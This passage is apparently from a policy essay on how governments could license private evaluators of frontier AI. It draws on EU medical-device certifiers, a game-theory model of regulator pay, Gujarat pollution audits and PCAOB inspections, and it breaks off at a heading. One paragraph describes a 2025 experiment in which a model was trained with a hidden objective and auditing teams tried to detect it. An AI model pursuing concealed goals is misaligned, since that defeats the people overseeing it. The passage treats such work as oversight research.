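State measures have given the same kind of decision to other agencies. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes three of them. Connecticut has gone furthest, passing a law in spring 2026 that sets up a multi-year pilot. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a developer certified by one of them gets partial protection in court. California's SB 813, which failed, would have let the attorney general accredit private bodies and protected developers who met those bodies' standards from tort liability. Virginia has only asked a state commission to study the idea.

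Connecticut's department ordinarily licenses plumbers, electricians and other tradespeople. It has audit expertise: it knows how to check qualifications, handle complaints and discipline licensees. It has had no reason to learn how to judge whether a test of an AI model measures what it is meant to. An attorney general's office is in much the same position, since its staff are mostly lawyers. Yet the California bill, as first written in 2025, had the attorney general consider whether an applicant's plan would mitigate risk acceptably, and it included among the grounds for revocation that technology had made the applicant's methods obsolete. Both criteria reappear in the FRONTIER Act.

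A bad licensing decision would do less harm in Connecticut than it would have in California. Where a certificate is only evidence in a developer's favour, an injured person can call an expert to explain why the certifier's tests were worthless, and a judge or jury can agree. The state then gets some expertise for judging certifiers from the litigants, though only one case at a time and after the harm has happened. If a certificate shielded the developer completely, nobody would hear that expert. How much the licensing agency needs to know therefore depends on the certificate's legal effect. The agency needs to know a great deal under the FRONTIER Act, because developers have to hire an IVO and the IVO is almost immune from suit.

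A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 avoids the licensing decision because evaluators would need no licence, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They would only register with the Commerce Department, and AI companies could pay them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a summary of the story that revealed the draft, an evaluator that found an imminent risk of one of the listed catastrophes would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

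The draft's registry needs only clerks, but the government would still need expertise to judge evaluators, and would need it later, when there is less time to find it. The government could block a model only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Its best evidence might be a report by an evaluator whose methods no official had ever examined, and the developer's lawyers would certainly examine them. If the evaluator missed the danger, the department would probably not hear about it.

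Critics attacked the draft mainly for limiting the government's powers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) complains that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic said that the draft reflected proposals it had promoted openly since June, but after the backlash it promised to revise part of the text. There is still a case for registration, because a licensing office that cannot tell good methods from bad may exclude a clever newcomer and admit a mediocre but well-connected applicant. Its licence would also mislead people who might otherwise have checked for themselves.

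### Accrediting procedures and staff

Accreditation, which many industries already use, is a middle option between fully judging an applicant's methods and merely keeping a registry. A certifier checks companies or products against a standard, and an accreditation body checks the certifier. Most European countries have a single national accreditation body. The United Kingdom's, UKAS, is a private non-profit company that the government has appointed.

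Two international standards govern the usual arrangement. ISO/IEC 17065 requires organisations that certify products, processes and services to stay impartial, define what their staff must know, keep records, and be able to cover their liabilities. They may not consult on the products they certify, and the people who make the final decision on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. ISO/IEC 17011 covers the accreditation bodies, which review a certifier's documents, visit its offices, sample its files and watch its staff at work, a practice called witnessing. They must repeat the full process at least every five years and assess part of the certifier's work at least every two.

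Much of this is audit expertise, which a licensing agency could get cheaply by requiring IVOs to hold accreditation. That expertise would be useful because an IVO whose salespeople can overrule its testers is unreliable however good its tests are, and an accreditor would probably notice the problem.

A certifier under ISO/IEC 17065 works to requirements that someone else has already specified. When an accreditor watches a laboratory test a doll's flammability, a published rule specifies the angle, distance and time, and the accreditor only needs to check that the laboratory follows it. In a regulatory market, however, the private regulators are supposed to invent the tests. An accreditor could confirm that a private regulator had followed its own test, but this would not show whether the test was any good.

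Accreditors have a procedure for new methods. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory that develops its own method to validate it by producing evidence that it works for its intended purpose. The accreditor then reviews that evidence, usually with the help of an outside technical expert. A laboratory with a new way to measure lead in paint can try it on samples prepared with a known amount of lead. A test of whether an AI model could help cause an epidemic can't be checked this way, because nobody has a set of models whose true danger is known. Reviewing the validation of such a test would take the same expertise in judging tests that the agency had hoped to do without, and the accreditor would have to find the experts instead.

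Accreditation already exists for AI in a limited form. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies against the main international standard for managing AI. That management standard covers policies and procedures, so certifiers can do their job competently without finding out how any of a company's models respond to attacks.

The British government considered the question in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap*, published in September 2025. "Assurance" here means evaluating AI systems and telling others how far they can be trusted. The government estimated that the British assurance market had more than 500 firms, and it looked at three ways to raise their quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying assurance processes, and accrediting firms. It decided that accreditation was premature because the field lacked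 settled standards for judging firms. It preferred to start with a voluntary code of ethics for professionals and a description of the skills they need, followed later by a certification or registration scheme. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

That order of work is reasonable, but it does not yet give a licensing agency much to rely on. A qualified professional is less likely to run a foolish test, just as a qualified surgeon is less likely to perform a foolish operation. But medical qualifications test knowledge the profession has already gathered, while frontier AI safety professionals still disagree about which tests work. The roadmap is a plan for a whole market, most of which deals with ordinary business software, so its caution about accreditation should apply even more strongly to tests for catastrophic risk.

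### Europe's medical-device certifiers

The European Union has tried something close to licensing private regulators on their procedures and staff for medical devices, which can kill people. Since the 1990s, a manufacturer of medium- or high-risk devices has had to get a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private company, designated by a national government. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and the certificate is valid throughout the EU. Under the original 1993 directive, governments designated these bodies using a short list of criteria covering independence, trained staff, facilities, confidentiality and insurance. Some national authorities applied the criteria much more rigorously than others.

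The best-known failure involved breast implants from the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which for years filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. A German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had certified the company's quality system. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after a rise in reports of ruptured implants.

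TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP's factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to a 2017 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. During those years TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. A woman who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough approved silicone. The court held that EU law imposed no general duty on notified bodies to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, though they had to act if they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

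An auditor might have detected the fraud with only the invoices and basic arithmetic, and would not have needed deep knowledge of silicone chemistry. The PIP case is therefore evidence that well-aimed audit expertise can be very valuable, and that a certifier with orderly procedures may still not apply it. The rules did not require the checks that mattered, so a supervisor who checked only whether TÜV Rheinland was following them would have found little to object to.

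A second, different kind of failure came to light in 2012, when reporters from the *BMJ*, a medical journal, and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a company and a metal-on-metal hip implant and asked notified bodies to consider certifying it. They based the design on a real implant that its manufacturer had recalled in 2010 after too many patients needed another operation. The dossier described the dangerous features, which someone with the right expertise could have recognised. The reporters still found notified bodies willing to help the fictitious hip towards approval.

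The reporters tested only a handful of bodies, chosen because they suspected them, so the sting cannot show how common such leniency was. It also did not establish whether the reviewers failed to understand the dossier or did not want to lose a customer. But a supervisor could not have exposed the problem by checking that the file was complete, because the reporters had made sure that it was. Exposing it required knowing that this sort of hip implant could shed harmful amounts of metal into a patient.

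After PIP, the European Commission and the national governments began to assess notified bodies jointly, at first voluntarily. A 2013 regulation made joint assessments compulsory. Officials from the Commission and other countries accompanied the national authority when it inspected a body, so one lenient government could no longer vouch for its own certifiers on everyone else's behalf. Inspectors often found poorly qualified staff and weak reviews of clinical evidence. The Commission also recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers.

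The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. Some left the field or lost permission for part of their work. The Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, made every body apply again under much longer and stricter rules. Only 20 had qualified when it took full effect in May 2021, and about 50 had by 2025. Strictness alone does not explain these totals, because Brexit removed the British bodies and some firms merged or decided that the new rules made the business unattractive.

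### What Europe's repair consisted of

The new rules rely partly on more expertise inside the private notified bodies. These bodies must have clinical experts permanently available, employed in-house where possible, and the staff who review devices must have a minimum number of years of relevant experience. The rules also strengthen auditing by requiring notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples, which would have made PIP's fraud much harder to hide.

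But the EU also added a good deal of public expertise for judging notified bodies. A team of three experts, one from the Commission and normally two from other countries' authorities, joins the national authority in examining each applicant. The law requires these experts to be competent in the types of device the applicant wants to certify. After designation, the national authority must verify the conclusions in a sample of the body's assessments, especially its assessments of clinical evidence. Each authority must have enough competent staff permanently available for these tasks. For some of the riskiest implants, a publicly appointed panel of specialists also reviews the notified body's report on the clinical evidence before the device can go on sale.

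Under the regulation, an applicant may submit an accreditation certificate as evidence that it meets the requirements on organisation and quality management, and the assessors must take it into account. The regulation has no such provision for the requirements on technical resources or on how the body reviews devices. After two decades of experience, European legislators accepted accreditors' work on the matters that auditors understand and left the technical questions to people who know about devices. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to certifiers for certain high-risk AI systems, requiring the national authorities that designate them to have competent staff, with expertise in fields such as AI where their work calls for it.

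It is harder to establish whether all this has made patients safer, because researchers can't observe what would have happened under the old rules, and devices changed over the same years. The drawbacks are easier to see. By October 2022, notified bodies had received about 8,100 applications under the new regulation and issued just under 2,000 certificates. The EU then gave manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to move existing devices to the new system, because hospitals might otherwise have lost products they needed. A government that licenses carefully may end up with too few certifiers to do the work, which would make it hard to close a bad one.

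Europe also had advantages that an American AI office would lack. Its governments could draw on one another's device inspectors, on hospital doctors and on decades of records about which implants failed. Even so, the first notified body did not qualify under the new regulation until January 2019, about fourteen months after applications opened. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for clients, so if the office is slow, existing companies can carry on without one. An Under Secretary under pressure to start the scheme would be tempted to license the applicants with the tidiest procedures and the best-qualified staff, and to assess their methods later.

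## A formal model of paying private regulators whose quality government cannot see

A licensing agency that cannot tell a thorough private regulator from a lax one might still get thorough work by changing how it pays. Companies rarely see how their travelling salespeople work, so they encourage good work by paying commission. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model in *Both eyes open* to work out which kinds of payment would make private regulators thorough in a regulatory market for AI. The journal version, by Bova et al. (2024), calls the private regulators "auditors" but has essentially the same model.

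Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Classical game theory assumes that players work out their best move. This model uses evolutionary game theory, which assumes only that players notice who is doing well, tend to copy them, and occasionally experiment. That suits a new market in which nobody yet knows what works, though Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a few very large AI companies may plan ahead more than they imitate.

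### The players and the race

The model has 50 private regulators and 50 developers. Each regulator chooses between thorough and lax work. Thorough work needs better tools and scarcer staff, so it yields a net profit of −1, compared with 0 for lax work. The units are arbitrary, and only the gap between them matters. In the main simulations, a thorough regulator catches an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time, and a lax one never does.

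The government cannot see which private regulators are thorough, but developers find out before deciding how safe to be. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is thorough.

In the model, developers race in pairs to bring a new AI system to market. In the main worked example, a developer that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a 60 per cent chance of a disaster that wipes out its gains. If its regulator catches it, the developer must slow to half the speed of a safe one.

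With those figures, the model's formulas give two safe rivals 49 each under lax regulators and two unsafe rivals 30 each, so both would be better off if both were safe. But a safe developer racing an unsafe one earns −1, and the fear of that outcome pushes both towards skipping safety. Under thorough regulators, a safe developer with an unsafe rival earns 39, because the regulator will probably catch the rival and slow it down. Skipping safety too would earn it only about 25. Safety is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

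Bova et al. call the range of such cases the "dilemma zone". In it, unregulated developers would be unsafe, although they would do better as a group if all were safe. When unsafe developers have a 1.5-fold speed advantage, the zone covers disaster risks from about 33 to 78 per cent. Below that range, the extra speed is worth the risk in the model. Above it, developers are careful even without a regulator.

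These risks are enormous partly because the basic model counts only the developers' gains and losses. When Bova et al. add harm to outsiders equal to a fifth of the benefit of getting the technology early, thorough regulation becomes worthwhile in many more cases.

### Three ways to pay

Suppose the government pays a private regulator an amount g for each developer it oversees. The table shows what the regulator earns per developer under three payment rules, assuming developers are safe only when their regulator is thorough.

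| Payment rule | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Flat payment to everyone | g − 1 | g |
| Bounty for each unsafe developer caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment to everyone, withdrawn after a missed violation | g − 1 | 0 |

The flat payment fails because it goes to both kinds of regulator. Lax work stays ahead by 1 however generous the government is.

A bounty for catching unsafe developers does not keep a regulator thorough, although only a thorough regulator can earn it. If every developer were always unsafe, a thorough regulator would earn 0.6g − 1, where g is the bounty, which is a profit once g is above about 1.7. But developers can see that their regulator is thorough, so they start to behave safely. The regulator then has nobody to catch and earns −1 whatever the size of the bounty. It cuts back, and the developers go back to skipping safety.

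In their main simulations, Bova et al. set the bounty, g, at 1.2, which is too small to make thorough work profitable even if every developer is unsafe. A larger bounty would fail too, because regulators would stop earning it as soon as developers adapted.

Bova et al. recommend the third rule, which they call a "vigilant incentive". The government pays every private regulator and takes the money back from any that misses an unsafe developer. A thorough regulator keeps its payment because its developers are safe, while a lax one loses it because its developers are not. In general, thorough work pays better when

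g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

where r_l and r_h are the profits from lax and thorough work before any payment, and p_l is the chance that a lax regulator catches an unsafe developer. The square seems to come from the pairing of developers, with the regulator keeping its payment only if it catches both. With a profit gap of 1 and lax regulators that catch nothing, g has to be above 1. If lax regulators caught 30 per cent of unsafe developers, it would have to be above about 1.1.

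### What happens over time

In the simulations, players learn by copying others of their own kind. From time to time, a player compares itself with another, and the bigger the other's advantage, the more likely the player is to copy it. Bova et al. then calculate what share of the time the market spends in each combination of behaviours in the long run.

With bounties, no private regulator invests in thorough work, and developers in the dilemma zone remain unsafe. With the withdrawable payment, many private regulators in the zone become thorough and unsafe behaviour falls, but some regulators stay lax and some unsafe behaviour remains. If developers drift into being safe all the time, lax regulators have no violations to miss, so they earn 1.2 while thorough ones earn 0.2. Private regulators then become lax, and unsafe developers can return.

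Recovery from that state is slow. When developers are unsafe whatever their regulator does, a thorough regulator at g = 1.2 loses money, because it still misses some violations and forfeits its payment. Bova et al. report that raising g to 2 removes this obstacle, although their published payoff formula gives a threshold nearer 2.8. A higher payment also keeps private regulators policing developers when the risk is worth taking under the model.

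The ranking of the three rules stays the same in several variations of the model, but the best rule works less well if lax regulators catch some violations, players learn more slowly, or thorough work costs more. It fails if the extra cost of thorough work exceeds the payment. Adding bounties does little harm when they make up a tenth of the total payment, but destabilises the whole arrangement when they make up a fifth.

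The size of the AI industry matters more for policy. Cutting the number of private regulators from 50 to about ten changes nothing in the model, though Bova et al. expect it would if private regulators competed directly with one another. Cutting the number of developers to about ten weakens the effect. Chance plays a larger part in a small group, so developers' behaviour becomes noisier, and fewer private regulators are thorough in the dilemma zone, where thorough ones are needed. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover fewer than ten developers, so the weaker effect is closer to the real case.

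The model also leaves out two reasons to worry about lax regulators. It assigns private regulators to developers, so developers can't shop around for a lenient one, and they can't bribe their regulator or win it over. Bova et al. expect that in a real market developers would pay more to private regulators they thought would judge them favourably. That would widen the profit gap and require a larger payment.

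None of the numbers is an estimate for the real AI industry, so the model does not establish 1.2 as the right payment or 60 per cent as the right detection rate. The case against flat payments and bounties is more robust, because it needs only a few lines of arithmetic and holds wherever thorough work costs more and developers respond to it.

### A government that always finds out

The recommended rule works only if somebody discovers the violation that the private regulator missed. The private regulator will not report it, and the developer has strong reasons not to. In the model's formulas, a lax regulator loses its whole payment every time its developers are unsafe. The formulas include no probability of detection, so they implicitly assume that the government always finds out. They also assume that finding out costs the government nothing.

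Bova et al. write that to take a payment back, "the government must monitor AI incidents". They add that governments need to be "knowledgeable about cutting-edge AI deployments" and able to monitor developers independently, to find out whether private regulators are doing their job. In a footnote to the preprint, they say that the design immediately implies a need for another institution that monitors AI companies.

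In the model, a thorough private regulator catches 60 per cent of unsafe developers, and the government eventually learns about all the rest. This is possible because the government may find out later, when an accident has made the problem obvious. But a government that relies on accidents can only punish a lax regulator after the harm that the regulator was hired to prevent has occurred.

### When government discovers only some of the misses

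The following calculation, which is not in the paper, changes one assumption so that the government discovers a missed violation with probability q instead of always. Thorough work still costs 1 more than lax work, lax regulators catch nothing, and developers are safe only under thorough regulators.

A thorough regulator has no violations to miss, so it earns g − 1. A lax one keeps its payment unless the government finds out, so on average it earns (1 − q)g. Thorough work pays better when

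g − 1 > (1 − q)g

which simplifies to g > 1/q.

If the government discovers every miss, the payment has to be above 1, as in the paper. If it discovers half of them, the payment has to be above 2, and if it discovers one in twenty, above 20.

Suppose thorough work costs $1 million more per developer each year. A government that discovered one miss in twenty would have to pay more than $20 million per developer, or over $160 million a year for eight developers. The FRONTIER Act's more generous predecessor would have authorised $100 million a year. Raising q from one in twenty to one in two would cut the minimum bill by $144 million a year, enough to pay for many government testers.

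The government need not pay the reward in cash, because a private regulator that loses its licence loses its future profits, and a fine would add to that loss. The total that a lax regulator stands to lose has to exceed 1/q. Bova et al. find that a large enough penalty can eliminate lax regulation for all but the lowest risks, but they warn that if thorough regulators are also likely to be fined, nobody may enter the market.

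The total is limited because a small testing firm cannot pay a fine larger than its assets. Competition between private regulators, which is supposed to keep prices down, also limits the total by reducing the profits that make a licence worth protecting.

The value of q is likely to be lowest for the harms that matter most. If the government learns about unsafe development only from disasters, q is the chance that an unsafe developer causes one. In the worked example this chance is 60 per cent, so a payment of about 1.7 would be enough. If it were one in a thousand, the payment would have to exceed 1,000, and the government would take it back only after a disaster.

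The formula also understates how much an ignorant government must offer, because it assumes that officials never wrongly accuse a private regulator. Let f be the chance that they blame a thorough regulator for a miss that did not happen. A thorough regulator then earns (1 − f)g − 1, and the condition becomes g > 1/(q − f), as long as q is larger than f. If officials discover half of the real misses but also wrongly accuse 40 per cent of thorough regulators, they must offer more than 10, instead of more than 2.

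If officials are as likely to accuse a thorough regulator as a lax one, q equals f and no payment is large enough. A rich government can make up for discovering few misses by paying more, at least for a while, but paying more doesn't help if it can't tell a real miss from a false alarm. For AI, telling them apart usually takes judging expertise. An inspector of factory emissions can raise q without raising f much by repeating a sample of readings, but a repeated test of a frontier model may have the same flaw as the original.

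### The comparison with direct regulation

Bova et al. also compare their market with a government that regulates developers itself. They assume this government has the same 60 per cent detection rate and always does thorough work. It stops unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, whereas the market does not, because some private regulators keep returning to lax work.

The government does worse outside the zone. It keeps punishing developers even where speed is worth the risk in the model, so large benefits are lost. Private regulators mostly stop investing there, because they cannot deter the developers and would lose their payments anyway. Officials are unlikely to know in advance how risky a new technology is, so Bova et al. conclude that the market works better under uncertainty.

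This is a reasonable argument for relaxing regulation when it is not worth its cost, but it has little bearing on whether a market needs less public expertise. Giving both sides the same detection rate removes the expertise gap from the comparison. The model also assumes that the government in the market arrangement discovers every violation its private regulators miss. A government with that ability could use it to regulate developers directly, and a fair comparison would include the cost of that ability on the market side.

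Bova et al. describe the market and public oversight as "complements rather than substitutes" and call government monitoring essential.

### Later models by the same group

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by members of the group and other researchers, adds AI users to the model. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers decide whether to make it safe, and regulators decide whether to enforce the rules or cut corners. In the basic version, enforcement costs regulators money and earns them nothing extra, so they always do better by cutting corners, however harsh the punishment for unsafe developers.

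Alalawi and colleagues try two remedies. The first rewards regulators for catching unsafe developers. Under some conditions this produces a cycle in which unsafe developers appear, enforcement becomes profitable, developers become safe, enforcement stops being profitable, and unsafe developers return. The result in *Both eyes open* is worse for bounties, probably because developers in Alalawi and colleagues' model cannot see how hard a regulator is working before they choose.

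The second remedy relies on users refusing to adopt AI systems whose regulators have a bad reputation. Regulators receive funding only when users adopt the technology, so they have a reason to do good work. With funding of 4, this can lead to safe development and lasting trust when enforcement costs 0.5, but it does not when enforcement costs 5. Alalawi and colleagues think high costs are plausible for frontier AI, because testing it takes expensive computing and people whom AI companies also want to hire.

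Reputation replaces government discovery in this version, but the model assumes that everybody knows each regulator's reputation before the game starts. Somebody still has to find out which regulators deserve a good reputation. Alalawi and colleagues recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess large AI systems, and that governments and regulators invest in the expertise needed to help users see which regulators' methods are reliable.

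*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2026) adds the media, who can investigate developers themselves. Journalists could raise q, as the reporters with the fictitious hip implant did in Europe, but that sting also depended on specialist knowledge.

Two other follow-ups are less relevant to this problem. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) has language models play the parts of users, developers and regulators, with and without public information about regulators' reputations. Language models' choices in such a game are weak evidence of how a testing firm would behave. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies when users keep checking an AI system's output over many uses, and treats regulation as fixed.

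*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) is the follow-up most relevant to q. It models a series of increasingly capable AI systems and estimates how likely testers are to notice when one crosses a danger threshold. In its illustrations, testers miss the crossing a little under 10 per cent of the time when testing is modest but steady, about 40 per cent when testing becomes much weaker just above the threshold, and more than 80 per cent when the threshold itself lies beyond the well-tested range.

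If a government relied on tests like these to discover what private regulators had missed, the 1/q rule would require payments above about 1.1, 1.7 and 5 respectively. These figures are illustrative too, and the three researchers say it is hard to infer how sensitive real tests are. A government that tried to set its payments by the 1/q rule would have the same difficulty, because it can count only the misses it has discovered.

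## Rechecking the private regulators' work: evidence from pollution and financial audits

A licensing agency that wants to catch lax private regulators before an accident exposes them has to look for their mistakes. It can do this in several ways, which require quite different kinds of expertise.

### Ways to catch a lax regulator

The most direct way for a government agency to verify a private regulator's work is a back-check, in which the agency sends a second team to repeat a random sample of the regulator's inspections and compares the results. If both teams follow the same agreed method, the agency needs only the expertise to carry out the checks, and it can hire that from outside.

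An agency can also plant a fault and see whether the private regulator finds it, as the reporters with the fictitious hip implant did. The fault has to be realistic and hard to spot, so planting one in an AI model takes design expertise. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to work out what it was. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth failed; it could send the model messages but could not examine its internals or training data. An agency that ran such an exercise would therefore have to know whether a private regulator missed the fault because it was lax or because it lacked access.

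Comparing private regulators' results takes statistical skill but little knowledge of AI. If one regulator passes nearly every model while its rivals fail a third of theirs, the government should find out why. The regulator may be lenient, or its clients may be more careful. With fewer than ten developers in the market, there would be too few results to tell which.

Whistleblowers can reveal things that no test would, such as that a private regulator wrote its report before it had finished testing. Investigators with audit expertise can check that sort of tip against the records. But if the whistleblower says the tests were badly designed, the agency needs someone who can judge tests.

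An agency that waits for accidents needs the least expertise beforehand. But after an accident, it still needs the expertise to judge whether a competent private regulator would have caught the problem.

Back-checks have the best evidence behind them, and it comes from factories in western India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who measure the factories' emissions and report to the state's pollution board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing how these auditors were chosen, paid and checked would make them more honest.

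The existing scheme had strict rules. The members of each four-person audit team needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and the board recertified the team every two years. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. Accreditation relies on rules like these about staff and procedure. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and the board rarely looked at the results because it did not believe them.

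Many auditors charged too little to have been taking all the measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (just under $500) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. Some auditors would reportedly sell a report for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Under the new system:

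- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not pick a lenient one.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, which was enough to do the work and make a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter got 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

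Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of the plants under the old system to find out how honest auditors normally were.

Auditors under the old system were not very honest. The legal limit for soot and dust from a plant's boiler was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met it, and they put 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19 per cent of plants in that band and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed that a plant was complying.

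An official could have noticed that cluster of readings from the reports alone. But the cluster could have been innocent. Plants might have been spending just enough on pollution controls to get under the limit, or the government might have set the limit at a level they could narrowly meet. Ruling out these explanations required the back-checks.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, but auditors still put 39 per cent of soot readings just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so they evidently already knew how to do the job.

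The plants then became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and most of it seems to have come from the dirtiest plants, probably because the board reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The board did use such penalties. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about one plant in ten.

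The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference in average pollution. Capping the top 1 per cent of readings cuts the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

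Because the researchers introduced most of the changes as a package, the experiment can't show what back-checks would achieve on their own. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check at one of their plants. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Plants that could still choose their auditors would favor those with a reputation for leniency, and auditors paid too little to cover the cost of sampling would still skip it.

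### What made the back-checks possible

The pollution board needed very little knowledge to benefit from the back-checks. Someone had to draw a random sample and compare two sets of numbers, and the colleges could do the rest because everyone already agreed on how to measure pollution. The auditors and the colleges measured the same pollutants at the same outlet or chimney, with the same technology and standard procedures. The median back-check came ten days after the audit. Emissions vary from day to day, so two honestly taken readings can differ, but chance alone does not explain an auditor's readings being lower than the back-checks at plant after plant.

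Because the auditors had many clients, a 20 per cent chance of a back-check on each report made it hard to falsify them all without being checked. If a team audited 15 plants in a year, the most it could, and falsified every report, its chance of escaping every back-check would be 0.8^15, or about 4 per cent, assuming the checks were independent. A private regulator of AI with two clients might write only four regular reports a year. If it falsified all four, it would escape 41 per cent of the time at the same odds. But a government that received only sixteen such reports a year could afford to have all of them rechecked, if a second team could repeat the work.

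### Inspectors from the auditors' own trade

Financial audits are much harder to repeat than pollution readings, and the United States supervises them differently. Public companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, so these firms have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's auditors. After Enron's collapse and other accounting scandals, Congress largely kept this arrangement, but in 2002 it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit supervised by the SEC, to inspect the audit firms.

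The PCAOB does this by employing many auditors. During the vote on its 2026 budget, one board member said it had more than 500 experienced inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 firms and commonly review over 900 audits a year. It can recruit them because its salaries should, by law, be comparable to private ones. The 2026 budget was $362.1 million, according to the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*, and most of it comes from a fee on public companies and brokers. That was 9.4 per cent less than in 2025, and the board expected its total staff to fall from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. Umesh (2026) reported in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the board approved a further cut in November, to $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still had to clear.

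The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) shows how inspectors work. They reviewed parts of 64 of Deloitte's audits. They chose 48 because the audits looked risky and 12 at random. A special team picked the other four to study current concerns, such as audit work sent to offshore centres. In three of the 64, the inspectors concluded that Deloitte had signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it.

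In one of those three audits, Deloitte tested too small a sample of the client's revenue and tested no controls over the accuracy of certain prices. To find this, an inspector had to read Deloitte's file and know how large a sample would have been enough, which took judging expertise. A second measurement would not have revealed it. Inspectors have no direct access to the audited company's books or managers, so they often can't say whether its accounts are wrong, only that the auditor lacked good grounds for calling them right.

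Auditors can't predict which audits will be selected at random, but there are too few of these selections to estimate the rate of serious deficiencies precisely. None of the 12 Deloitte audits selected at random in 2025 had a serious deficiency. This shows only that the rate across all Deloitte's audits is probably below about 22 per cent, by the same calculation that applies to trials of an AI model with no failures. The PCAOB also warns that its selections are not a representative sample, and that results may not be comparable between years or firms.

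Recruiting from the industry can also undermine spot checks, which depend on surprise. Surprise is hard to preserve when inspectors hope to work for the firms they inspect. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG, another of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and through them obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review. KPMG staff then improved some of the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, the firm paid the SEC $50 million over this and cheating in its internal training exams.

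Research suggests that inspections improve audits, although researchers have to measure audit quality indirectly. For years, some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect local auditors whose clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting scholar, compared these auditors with foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect. Those open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that when inspectors faulted more of a firm's work, the firm became more willing to criticise the controls of clients whose accounts contained errors. Countries that kept inspectors out may also differ in other ways, but the two studies use different comparisons and both suggest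 that inspections help.

### An 8 per cent deficiency rate

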